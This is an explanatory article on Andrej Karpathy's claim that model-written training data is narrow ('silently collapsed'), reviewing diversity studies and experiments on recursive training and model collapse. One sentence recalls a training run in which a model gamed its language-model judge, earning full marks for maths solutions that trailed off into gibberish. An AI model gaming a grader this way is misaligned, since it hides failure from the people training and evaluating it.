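# Karpathy's claim that synthetic data is "silently collapsed", and what it means for models that train on their own outputs

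## What Karpathy claimed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Companies train LLMs on enormous amounts of text, and an obvious shortcut is to have a model write its own training material. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that this shortcut has a fault that is hard to see. He said that any one piece of a model's writing looks fine, but all of it together covers a tiny part of what could be said, and that a model that keeps training on its own writing gets worse.

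Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and led AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. He says he spent 2023 and 2024 back at OpenAI, building a team that worked on generating training data with models, so his claim about synthetic data concerns his former work. He joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, in 2026.

### The terms

A language model may give different answers to the same question because it draws each answer at random. Each draw is called a *sample*. The *output distribution* is the set of all outputs the model could give to a prompt, each with its probability.

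*Entropy* measures, in bits, how spread out a distribution is. If the possible outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and when there are N equally likely outputs this comes to log₂ N. A fair coin has 1 bit. Low entropy means few likely outputs, however many unlikely ones there may be.

*Synthetic data* is training data that a model wrote. *Self-training* means training a model on its own outputs or those of an earlier version. Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network to predict a huge body of text (*pretraining*), then tune it to follow instructions, please users and solve tasks (*post-training*). A *base model* is a model that has only been pretrained.

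The remaining two terms differ by one letter. *Mode collapse* is narrowness in one model's outputs at one time, when the model keeps giving the few most likely answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early post by the pseudonymous writer janus, described it as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defined it in measurable terms, as a large rise in the model's confidence in its output and a fall in the entropy of the output distribution. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common kind of post-training.) *Model collapse* is degradation over successive rounds in which models train on earlier models' outputs. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term known in this sense. One can measure mode collapse on a single model in an afternoon, while model collapse takes at least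 one more round of training to appear.

Writers often use "model collapse" and "mode collapse" interchangeably. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, uses "model collapse" for the low variety of tuned models' outputs, while the essay *you are not immune to mode collapse* extends "mode collapse" to include the effects of training on AI-written text. Karpathy says "collapsed" for both, and he argues that one leads to the other because training a model on its own narrow outputs degrades it.

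### The argument in the interview

Dwarkesh Patel released his interview with Karpathy on 17 October 2025 as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The collapse argument comes fifty minutes in. Karpathy had been complaining that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to a good result, extracts too little information from each attempt. He wanted models to review their own work and produce synthetic examples that make them better. Patel asked what the machine counterpart of daydreaming or reflecting might be. Karpathy would like synthetic data to work, and he made the collapse argument to explain what stands in its way.

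Karpathy gave the example of reading a book. When a language model trains on a book, it predicts each next word and picks up some knowledge by doing so. Karpathy said people learn differently. He described a book as "a set of prompts for me to do synthetic data generation." The reader thinks about the material, discusses it at a book club, reconciles it with what he already knows, and gains knowledge that way. Karpathy would love to see a stage of pretraining that does the same.

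Karpathy warned against having a model write down its thoughts about each chapter and then train on them. Each sample looks great, he said, but "the model will get much worse if you continue trying". He said the samples are "silently collapsed" and occupy "a very tiny manifold of the possible space of thoughts about content" (a manifold is, roughly, a thin surface inside a much larger space). If you ask for thoughts on the same chapter ten times, the ten answers are the same. As a demonstration, he suggested asking ChatGPT for a joke, since it "only has like three jokes" (EleutherAI's researchers call this an infamous observation).

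Karpathy considers people "a lot noisier" than models, but not biased in the statistical sense. Training on many people's thoughts averages out the noise, so ten people's untidy thoughts about a chapter provide more information than one person's. Drawing more samples from a collapsed model doesn't remove its bias, and the tenth sample adds almost nothing to the first nine.

The joke example also shows why the fault is silent. Suppose one source tells three jokes and another tells a thousand, all just as funny, and each source is equally likely to tell any of its jokes. The first has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, and the second log₂ 1000, about 10 bits. Someone who hears one joke from each cannot tell which source is which, but the small source must repeat a joke by the fourth draw. After k draws from N equally likely jokes, the average number of different jokes heard is N(1 − (1 −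 1/N)ᵏ). Ten draws give an average of 2.9 different jokes from the small source and almost 10 from the large one.

A model that keeps repeating a few jokes may still be able to produce many others. For example, it could put 97% of its probability on three jokes and spread the remaining 3% evenly over 997 others. Its entropy would be only about 2 bits, and ten draws would yield 3.2 different jokes on average.

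Someone who checks training data one document at a time would pass every joke from all of these sources, and so would an ordinary user. The essayist Gwern says in *mode collapse* that this is partly why the problem persists, because the tuning that removes variety often improves the default answer, which is the one people look at.

Karpathy spoke of "all of the samples you get from models", which would include base models, but the only example he named was a post-trained product. He had been more specific in a 2023 talk. In notes on that talk, which Lawrence Wu (2023) published as *State of GPT*, the loss of entropy occurs in tuned models, which often put most of their probability on a single next word. The example was a prompt that introduces a list of a hundred cool invented Pokémon names but gives only seven. A base model continues the list, and Karpathy argued that it can be better for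 such a task. If that is still his view, part of the collapse comes from choices developers make after pretraining.

### How sure he was

Karpathy first stated the claim flatly, then became more tentative. Two and a half minutes after introducing the idea, he said there was "possibly no fundamental solution to this". Patel asked what goes wrong with simple remedies, such as widening the probabilities the model draws from. Karpathy guessed that they "just don't work as well empirically", but the only reason he gave was that current models are collapsed. He thought the real explanation was probably that most tasks people want from models "don't actually demand diversity". Varied output is also harder to work with and evaluate, he said, so labs trying to make useful products do not preserve it. He made an exception for help with writing, where a model will silently give everyone the same stuff.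 He also said that neglecting diversity causes problems when models have to write training data. "We're shooting ourselves in the foot," he said, adding that the labs should possibly try harder.

One of these explanations weakens the evidence for the other. If the labs have had little reason to keep entropy up, the narrowness of their models is poor evidence that doing so is difficult.

Patel asked why he had called the problem fundamental. "I don't know if it's super fundamental," Karpathy said, and he was not sure he had meant to say so. He had not done the experiments, but he thought one could probably regularise the entropy, that is, add a term to the training objective that rewards varied outputs. In its simplest form, the model would then maximise E[R] + λH instead of E[R], where R is the usual reward, H is the entropy of the outputs and λ sets the weight on entropy. He expected drift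 to be a difficulty. H rises whether probability spreads over new ideas or over rare words, so the model might start "making up its own language". Controlling the distribution is "just tricky", he concluded. A cruder remedy is to leave the training alone and turn up the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Gwern argues that mode collapse makes this useless, because a collapsed model's completions stay the same at every temperature.

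Karpathy also offered an analogy with people. He said children say shocking things because they have "not yet collapsed", whereas adults revisit the same thoughts and learn more slowly. Patel brought up a paper which proposes that dreams evolved to prevent this collapse by putting the sleeper in strange situations. Karpathy found the idea interesting and recommended talking to other people as a source of entropy. The analogy is a little at odds with his earlier remark that humans, unlike models, keep "a huge amount of entropy".

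In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the problem has "'skill issue' written all over it", meaning that a competent effort would fix it. He said there were many things he would want to try but did not name any. He also wished that Karpathy's answer had been five minutes longer, or fifty. That seems the fairer complaint, since neither he nor Karpathy cited an experiment on whether continued training does the damage Karpathy claimed.

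### Four claims and a forecast

Karpathy's argument contains four statements, and each could be true or false without settling the rest.

1. A model's outputs are narrow compared with what people would produce. Anyone can test this by drawing many samples and counting.
2. Single samples do not show the narrowness. Given good but narrow outputs, this is close to arithmetic. It would fail if narrow writing carried some visible mark, such as stock phrases that a reader learns to spot.
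3. Continued training on such outputs makes the model worse. Only training runs can settle this, and the dose matters, since Karpathy spoke of training on "too much of your own stuff".
4. The harm limits how far models can improve themselves.

Karpathy was most tentative about the limit on self-improvement. He called generating synthetic data while keeping the entropy "a research problem". Patel, not Karpathy, concluded that one cannot keep scaling up reflection on the same material and expect returns. Patel's description of the episode is stronger still: "model collapse prevents LLMs from learning the way humans do".

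The claim is narrower still, because elsewhere in the conversation Karpathy spoke well of two practices in which models learn from machine-written text. One is reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. He thinks it is crude, but he said it can lead a model to solutions "that a human might never come up with". The other is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a better one and, in his words, "works extremely well". This kind of reinforcement learning has a *verifier*, meaning anything outside the generating model's own judgment that checks an output, such as a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker. Distillation has a stronger teacher. Karpathy was describing a model that has neither when generating thoughts about a book chapter. He did not think a second language model would work as the judge for long, and recalled a training run in which the judge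 gave full marks to maths solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Even if he is right about the chapter, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems by any method, could still happen in other ways.

In the opening minutes, Karpathy said that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work, which is the forecast in the episode's title. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this is a stricter sense than many programmers use. Karpathy said the agents of the day fell short because they were not intelligent or multimodal enough, could not use a computer well, and lacked continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He based the forecast on intuition from some fifteen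 years of watching predictions in the field, not on the collapse argument. The problems seemed to him tractable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

He added another reason later, when Patel raised the prospect of AI automating AI research. Models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", Karpathy said, and this was part of why his timelines were longer. He had just spent over a month writing nanochat, a compact program of about 8,000 lines for building a ChatGPT-like system. Coding agents kept trying to put back a standard component for synchronising the processors, which he had deliberately replaced with his own. This may sound like collapse by another name, but he blamed the models' excessive memory of how people usually write such code. When Patel asked whether too much memory was connected with model collapse, Karpathy was not sure and called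 it "almost like a separate axis". (His low opinion of agents did not last: within two months, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he had completely reversed it.)

Karpathy's forecast of a decade was slow only by the standards of his own circle. Fortune (2025) compared it with a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. It also reported Karpathy's reply that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Zvi thought a decade was "an eternity" for useful agents, but less strange if Karpathy meant full AGI.

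The forecast has one indirect link to collapse, through continual learning, though Karpathy did not draw the connection himself. He suggested that human sleep distils the day's events into the brain, and that models have no equivalent phase in which they review what happened, generate synthetic data from it and train on the result. If what a model generates about its day is as narrow as what it generates about a chapter, collapse would obstruct continual learning, one of the missing abilities he gave as reasons for forecasting a decade.

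## How varied the outputs of released models are

### Jokes and single words

Karpathy's remark about ChatGPT's three jokes was not much of an exaggeration in early 2023. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times between January and March 2023, using ten different wordings and a new conversation for each request. Of the 1,008 jokes it produced, 917 were repetitions of the same 25. Four jokes, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and atoms, made up about half the total. The wording of the request made no noticeable difference.

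All 25 were existing jokes that an ordinary internet search turns up word for word. Small differences in wording hid some of the repetition. After the researchers removed exact duplicates, as a developer might when filtering this material, they still had 348 different responses. Cutting opening phrases such as "How about this one" left 128. They identified the 25 only after grouping the responses by pun.

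*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the joke test on 2026 models, though it asks for words instead of jokes. It gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. Across all the models, 95% of the trees were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". How common these words are in ordinary text does not explain the result. If models drew from the same set of answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer would make up 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%.

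People also favor some answers over others, such as "oak" over "larch", so the figures need a human comparison. Parikh found one for 20 categories in a psychological survey that recorded the first example each participant gave. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. The comparison is rough, since the participants were American undergraduates of around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. It also compares many models with many people, whereas Karpathy was talking about one model answering ten times. Individual models in the census differed widely in how often they repeated themselves. One version of the Chinese model DeepSeek, v3-0324, gave the same answer all eight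 times in 35 of the 96 categories, while a later version, v3.2, did so in only 7.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Naming a tree is a much simpler task than giving thoughts about a book chapter. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers, using a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time. The original version reported that the 1,250 responses formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

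Jiang and colleagues measured sameness with embeddings. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the similarity of two responses u and v is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Arrows that point the same way score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Two responses from one model to the same prompt typically scored above 0.8, while responses to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

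Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison group that makes this gap look so large. A blurb for an invented religion and an answer about oxygen in the air share no subject, vocabulary or format, so any two sensible answers to one question will be closer than that, whoever writes them. The useful comparison is between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in the original data by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the ideas. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers say the same thing. Even so, 61% of the same-prompt pairs in the original study scored above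 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains under the fairer comparison.

The critics also collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label the image in each. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest formed a long tail of sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, glaciers and candles, much of it from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, the river's share was 85%. In the original study's data it was 90%, and weaving had 3.3%. Two clusters was therefore the wrong description, but the metaphors are still concentrated on one image, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute. They found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which makes it a favourable example for the hivemind thesis. A revision of *Artificial Hivemind* from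 October 2026 describes "two visually prominent regions" instead of two clusters and accepts that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Neither team knows how people would have answered. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and a thousand people might well rely on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

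*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an existing collection of volunteers' answers. It compares 23 open models with people on the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average embedding similarity was 0.857 for two answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two people. A simple count of shared four-character sequences also showed a gap, with 0.275 for one model and 0.133 for different people. The models wrote about four times as much as people, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the result. The human data is the weakest part of the study, with only about three answers per prompt. Comparing one model with several people could also be considered unfair, though Karpathy made the same comparison.

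The first part of his claim holds up reasonably well, though how much narrower models are depends heavily on the measure. There is less direct evidence that single samples conceal the narrowness. The best comes from Doshi and Hauser's 2024 study of writers who used AI. It found that help from a model raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). A judge who read one story at a time would see the improvement but not the similarity.

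### Where the narrowness comes from

In a 2023 talk, Karpathy attributed the loss of entropy to post-training, and much of the literature supports this. West and Potts reported in 2025 that base models do better than tuned ones on randomness and creativity. Parikh reviews other work that supports the same view. Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety, and Liu traced repetition within a model to training on preferences. Karouzos and colleagues tried to identify the stage of post-training at which variety disappears.

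West has since argued that the similarity arises earlier in training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. The models first train on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning), then on ranked pairs of answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The researchers drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests at every stage. After instruction tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and the later stages added only a little. Different ideas can also score 0.7, so the level itself is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. The small change between stages is stronger evidence, and it counts against blaming human preferences or reinforcement learning for most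 of the loss of variety.

To test whether instruction tuning creates the narrowness or merely exposes it, Fortier and colleagues tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples that they controlled. They first added 30 metaphors to teach the format, none about the five topics they would test. The tuned model still favoured one image for four of the five. They then added a single metaphor for each test topic. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new samples when it was already the model's most common one, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

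The paper concludes that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because in the next experiment the model learned the implausible time metaphor from only five to seven copies in a training set of a thousand examples. The result also comes from only one small model and one kind of task.

They also found the favourites in base models without any tuning. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 compared time to rubber bands, worms and many other things. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the continuations compared time to a river. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% of cases. The base model can thus write in a varied way or in the narrow manner of a helpful assistant, and post-training makes the narrow manner the default.

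The census found a similar split between training stages. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the entropy of the one-word answers was 3.19 bits in the base model, 1.35 after instruction tuning and 1.09 at the end of training. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions. But Parikh also compared the probabilities of the leading answers in each category directly. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and instruction tuning did not raise that share. "Serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but it made up 14% of answers after instruction tuning and 2% after later training.

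Later training can evidently also widen the outputs. The two DeepSeek versions share the same pretraining, yet one is repetitive and the other is among the most varied models in the census. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also shows that tuning on examples has no built-in bias towards collapse. Depending on the model and the data, outputs can even be more varied than the target. Most of the outputs a model favours seem to come from pretraining, while post-training determines how often the model produces them.

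### How preference training sharpens the favourites

The mathematics of preference training shows how this can happen. Developers usually reward the model for answers that people like, but penalise it for moving too far from where it started. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for an answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

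π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If two answers are equally likely before training, the ratio of their probabilities afterward is exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. With Δr = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the better answer becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. Perfect training can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that is only slightly worse. GX-Chen and colleagues make a general argument of this kind in *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. According to Parikh's summary, they show that common settings produce a target distribution with a single peak. Spurious reward differences would have the same effect, and Jiang and colleagues found that the models that score answers during training often give different scores to answers that people rate about equally.

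Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a specific source for such differences. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour typical answers even when others are just as good. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset of human ratings, each pair answering the same prompt with equal correctness. Raters found the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. The reward then has two parts, true quality and a bonus for typicality:

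r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. Putting this reward into the first formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters, and because γ is greater than 1, it exaggerates the starting model's preferences. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 3. After training, their probabilities are 78%, 17% and 5%, and the entropy has fallen from about 1.5 bits to 0.9. If the jokes had started out equally likely, they would have stayed that way, which fits the finding that the favourites come from pretraining.

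The preference for typical answers doesn't fully explain why models' outputs become less varied. Some of that preference may be deserved, because a typical answer may be clearer than an equally correct alternative. A more serious problem with the explanation is that OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 lost the most variety during instruction tuning, before any preference training.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no new training. If training has pushed a model towards its most likely response, a user can write a prompt whose most likely response is itself varied. Their prompt asks for five answers sampled from the full distribution, each with its probability. The models kept returning California and Texas when asked for one American state at a time, but when asked for a distribution, they gave probabilities close to how often each state's name occurs in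 a large body of pretraining text. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

Asking a model to state probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may add little to asking for all the answers at once. In tests for *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as the plain request, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling.

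Asking a model for more answers can bring out variety that its first answer doesn't show. *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes a small test in which three 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told the joke about atoms that "make up everything", an old favourite of ChatGPT's. When each model was asked for five more jokes, only one joke overlapped.

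It is less clear how much of that reserve prompting can reach. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and every one raised the measured diversity of the embeddings. This counts against *Artificial Hivemind*'s original conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. But the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 at best, which could be due to chance. Similarly, when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of all answers were durian.

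Prompts can also narrow the outputs. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated part of the census but asked for answers in JSON, the structured format programs usually use to exchange data. The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. People who use programs to generate synthetic data are likely to request such a format, so the training data may be less varied than the answers people see in a chat window.

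### Repetition and reasoning

Most of these tests use tasks for which any answer will do, so they are weak evidence about Karpathy's "possible space of thoughts". *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) points out that variation is valuable in brainstorming but a sign of error in factual questions, and that in programming many different solutions can be equally correct. Always naming the oak when asked for a tree does not make a model worse at proofs. A model with narrow reasoning would keep trying the same failed approach to a problem when another would have worked, and counting the metaphors it produces cannot detect this.

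These studies also measure a model's outputs without repeatedly training the model on them. Zhang and colleagues came closest to Karpathy's worry when they used verbalized sampling to generate synthetic maths data. The data was more varied than data from direct prompting, and it improved performance on maths tasks.

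## Theory and experiments on training with model-written text

Karpathy's third claim is that a model gets worse if it keeps training on its own outputs. Researchers had studied this for years before the interview, both by analyzing simple cases mathematically and by repeatedly training small language models on model-written text. Whether the model gets worse depends on what happens to the original data and how the model's outputs are sampled.

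### How repeated copying loses information

The best-known account of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024). It describes three sources of error that build up when each model learns from the one before. Statistical error arises because a finite sample can miss rare events. Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best model even with unlimited data. In early collapse, the model loses the rare events in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variance.

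Statistical error can cause collapse by itself. Suppose the model is just a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw n numbers from that, and so on. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is

s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right averages σ² and the second averages σ²/n, so the expected variance after one round is σ²(1 − 1/n). After t rounds it is σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

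Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the standard correction, keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. With n = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs in which the variance grows keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the related point that error averaged over many runs can fail to reveal collapse.

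Rare answers disappear in a similar way. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 200 samples 13% of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives that answer a probability of zero, so it can never come back. After ten rounds of sampling and retraining, the chance that it has disappeared is about 70%.

With large samples, however, collapse is very slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds before a bell curve collapses grows in proportion to n, the number of samples per round. By their formula, a word that occurs 1,000 times in the original data has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 rounds. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) state that the expected time until only one answer is left is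 proportional to the number of samples per round multiplied by the starting entropy. They write that this model, taken at face value, means total collapse "poses virtually no present threat". Rare answers would disappear much earlier, but if a model trains on millions of samples, sampling error alone would not ruin it within a few rounds.

### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which is small at 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles from the wikitext2 dataset. Then they had it continue each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 64 more, trained the next generation on the results, and repeated the process. They give examples from as late as generation nine. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.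 On the original articles, perplexity was 115 before any tuning and 34 after training on the real text.

Generations trained without any original data lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If that means perplexity rose from 34, they still did far better than the untuned model. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor. The text itself changed more dramatically. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation nine wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

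The models increasingly wrote text that the first model considered likely, along with some text that it would never have produced. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity. But the team generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so the training data was narrower than the model's own distribution from the start. This makes the experiment more like Karpathy's case, although it is a weaker test of the sampling theory.

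### Adding data instead of replacing it

The experiment's harshest condition threw away all the earlier data in every round, which a developer would have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. In a simple problem, fitting a linear model again and again to its own noisy predictions, the expected errors after n rounds are

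replacing: c × n

adding: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

where c is the error after training on the real data alone. After ten rounds, replacing the data makes the error 10 times as large, while adding to it makes it only 1.55 times as large. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise contributes 1/n² to the squared error, and the sum of these contributions has a limit.

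The team then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the test loss of a 9-million-parameter model, where lower is better. At a temperature of 0.3, the model mostly picks the words to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, adding | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
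|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

With narrow sampling, replacing the earlier data with model-written text raised the loss to 9.85, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with about 6 in the first round. Adding the model-written text to the earlier data prevented this, at least for four rounds. The larger quantity of data alone doesn't explain the difference, because the loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4 when fully synthetic datasets grew at the same rate.

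GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it is weak evidence about the full variety of human writing. In the team's tests on other kinds of data, a model that generated faces slowly got worse even with the added data, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Larger models can make the problem worse, although beyond a certain size they may reduce it without removing it.

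A simpler problem shows how so little synthetic data can matter. Suppose you estimate an average from N measurements with variance σ², and a share p of them comes from a source that is always off by b. The expected squared error is

σ²/N + p²b²

More measurements shrink the first term but not the second. If p is 1% and b equals σ, the two terms are equal at N = 10,000, and after that, more data can at most halve the error. This assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, that the synthetic data is wrong in a consistent direction, and that the learner treats all the data alike. Dohmatob and colleagues' proof is for a regression problem with similar assumptions. A lab that knows which of its data is synthetic can use a smaller share of it or give it less weight.

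The two papers seem to contradict each other partly because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that error keeps growing from round to round. Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that error stops falling as the dataset grows, which can happen after a single round and without the model getting worse. Others use the word for lost tails or vanishing variance. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature. Karpathy's claim is closest to the growing-error definition, so a result about diminishing returns from more data does not confirm it.

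### Starting from a narrow model

The theory of sampling error usually starts from real data and a model that copies it accurately, but the model Karpathy describes already has a narrow range of outputs before the first round. By the D × H formula, a source with three equally likely jokes would collapse to one joke in about a sixth as many rounds as a source with a thousand, although with large samples it would still take a very large number of rounds.

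Repeated sharpening is a faster route to collapse. Sampling at temperature T changes each probability p into

p^(1/T) / Σ pᵢ^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature T below 1 exaggerates the model's preferences, just as a typicality bonus in preference training does. Suppose a model again starts with three jokes at 50%, 30% and 20%, and each round we sample from the latest model at T = 0.7 and train a perfect copy on the results. After five rounds, the most common joke has 95% of the probability. This happens without any sampling error, so a larger sample would not prevent it.

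But a narrow model that trains on a large, faithful sample of its own outputs learns the distribution it already has. It becomes narrower only if something sharpens the outputs again in every round, such as a low temperature, beam search or more preference training. The damage can come sooner when a varied base model trains on a chatbot's text, because a single round could pass on the chatbot's habits.

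Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, found that sharpening can also stop the remedy of adding data from working. They trained a small language model on three novels and kept adding its own text to the training set. The loss rose by about 0.0001 per round at T = 1 and by 0.0087 per round at T = 0.7, about 90 times as fast. This may not conflict with the earlier result for T = 0.3, because a rise of that size would be hard to notice in four rounds.

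Their proposed remedy is similar to the entropy bonus that Karpathy suggested. During training, the model also learns from samples that it draws at a high temperature, which flattens its distribution. This kept the small model's loss steady, but it only slowed the damage to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI. After 15 rounds of sampling at a temperature of 0.8, GPT-2's perplexity was about 980 with the remedy and 1,960 without it.

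A software mistake may have caused some of the fast collapses in such experiments. Programs produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Liu and Han (2026) showed in *Break Step* that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives every request in a batch the same random draws if they share a seed. If the next round uses the same seed, the draws favor the same words again, and each round of training makes those words more likely. In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds. Changing the seed each round kept it at 95%, and giving each request its own seed kept it above 99%.

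Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published study of model collapse. In the data released for one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. They did not check how many other studies the pattern affects. It is unlikely to explain the result in Nature, because that study generated text with beam search, which does not normally use random draws.

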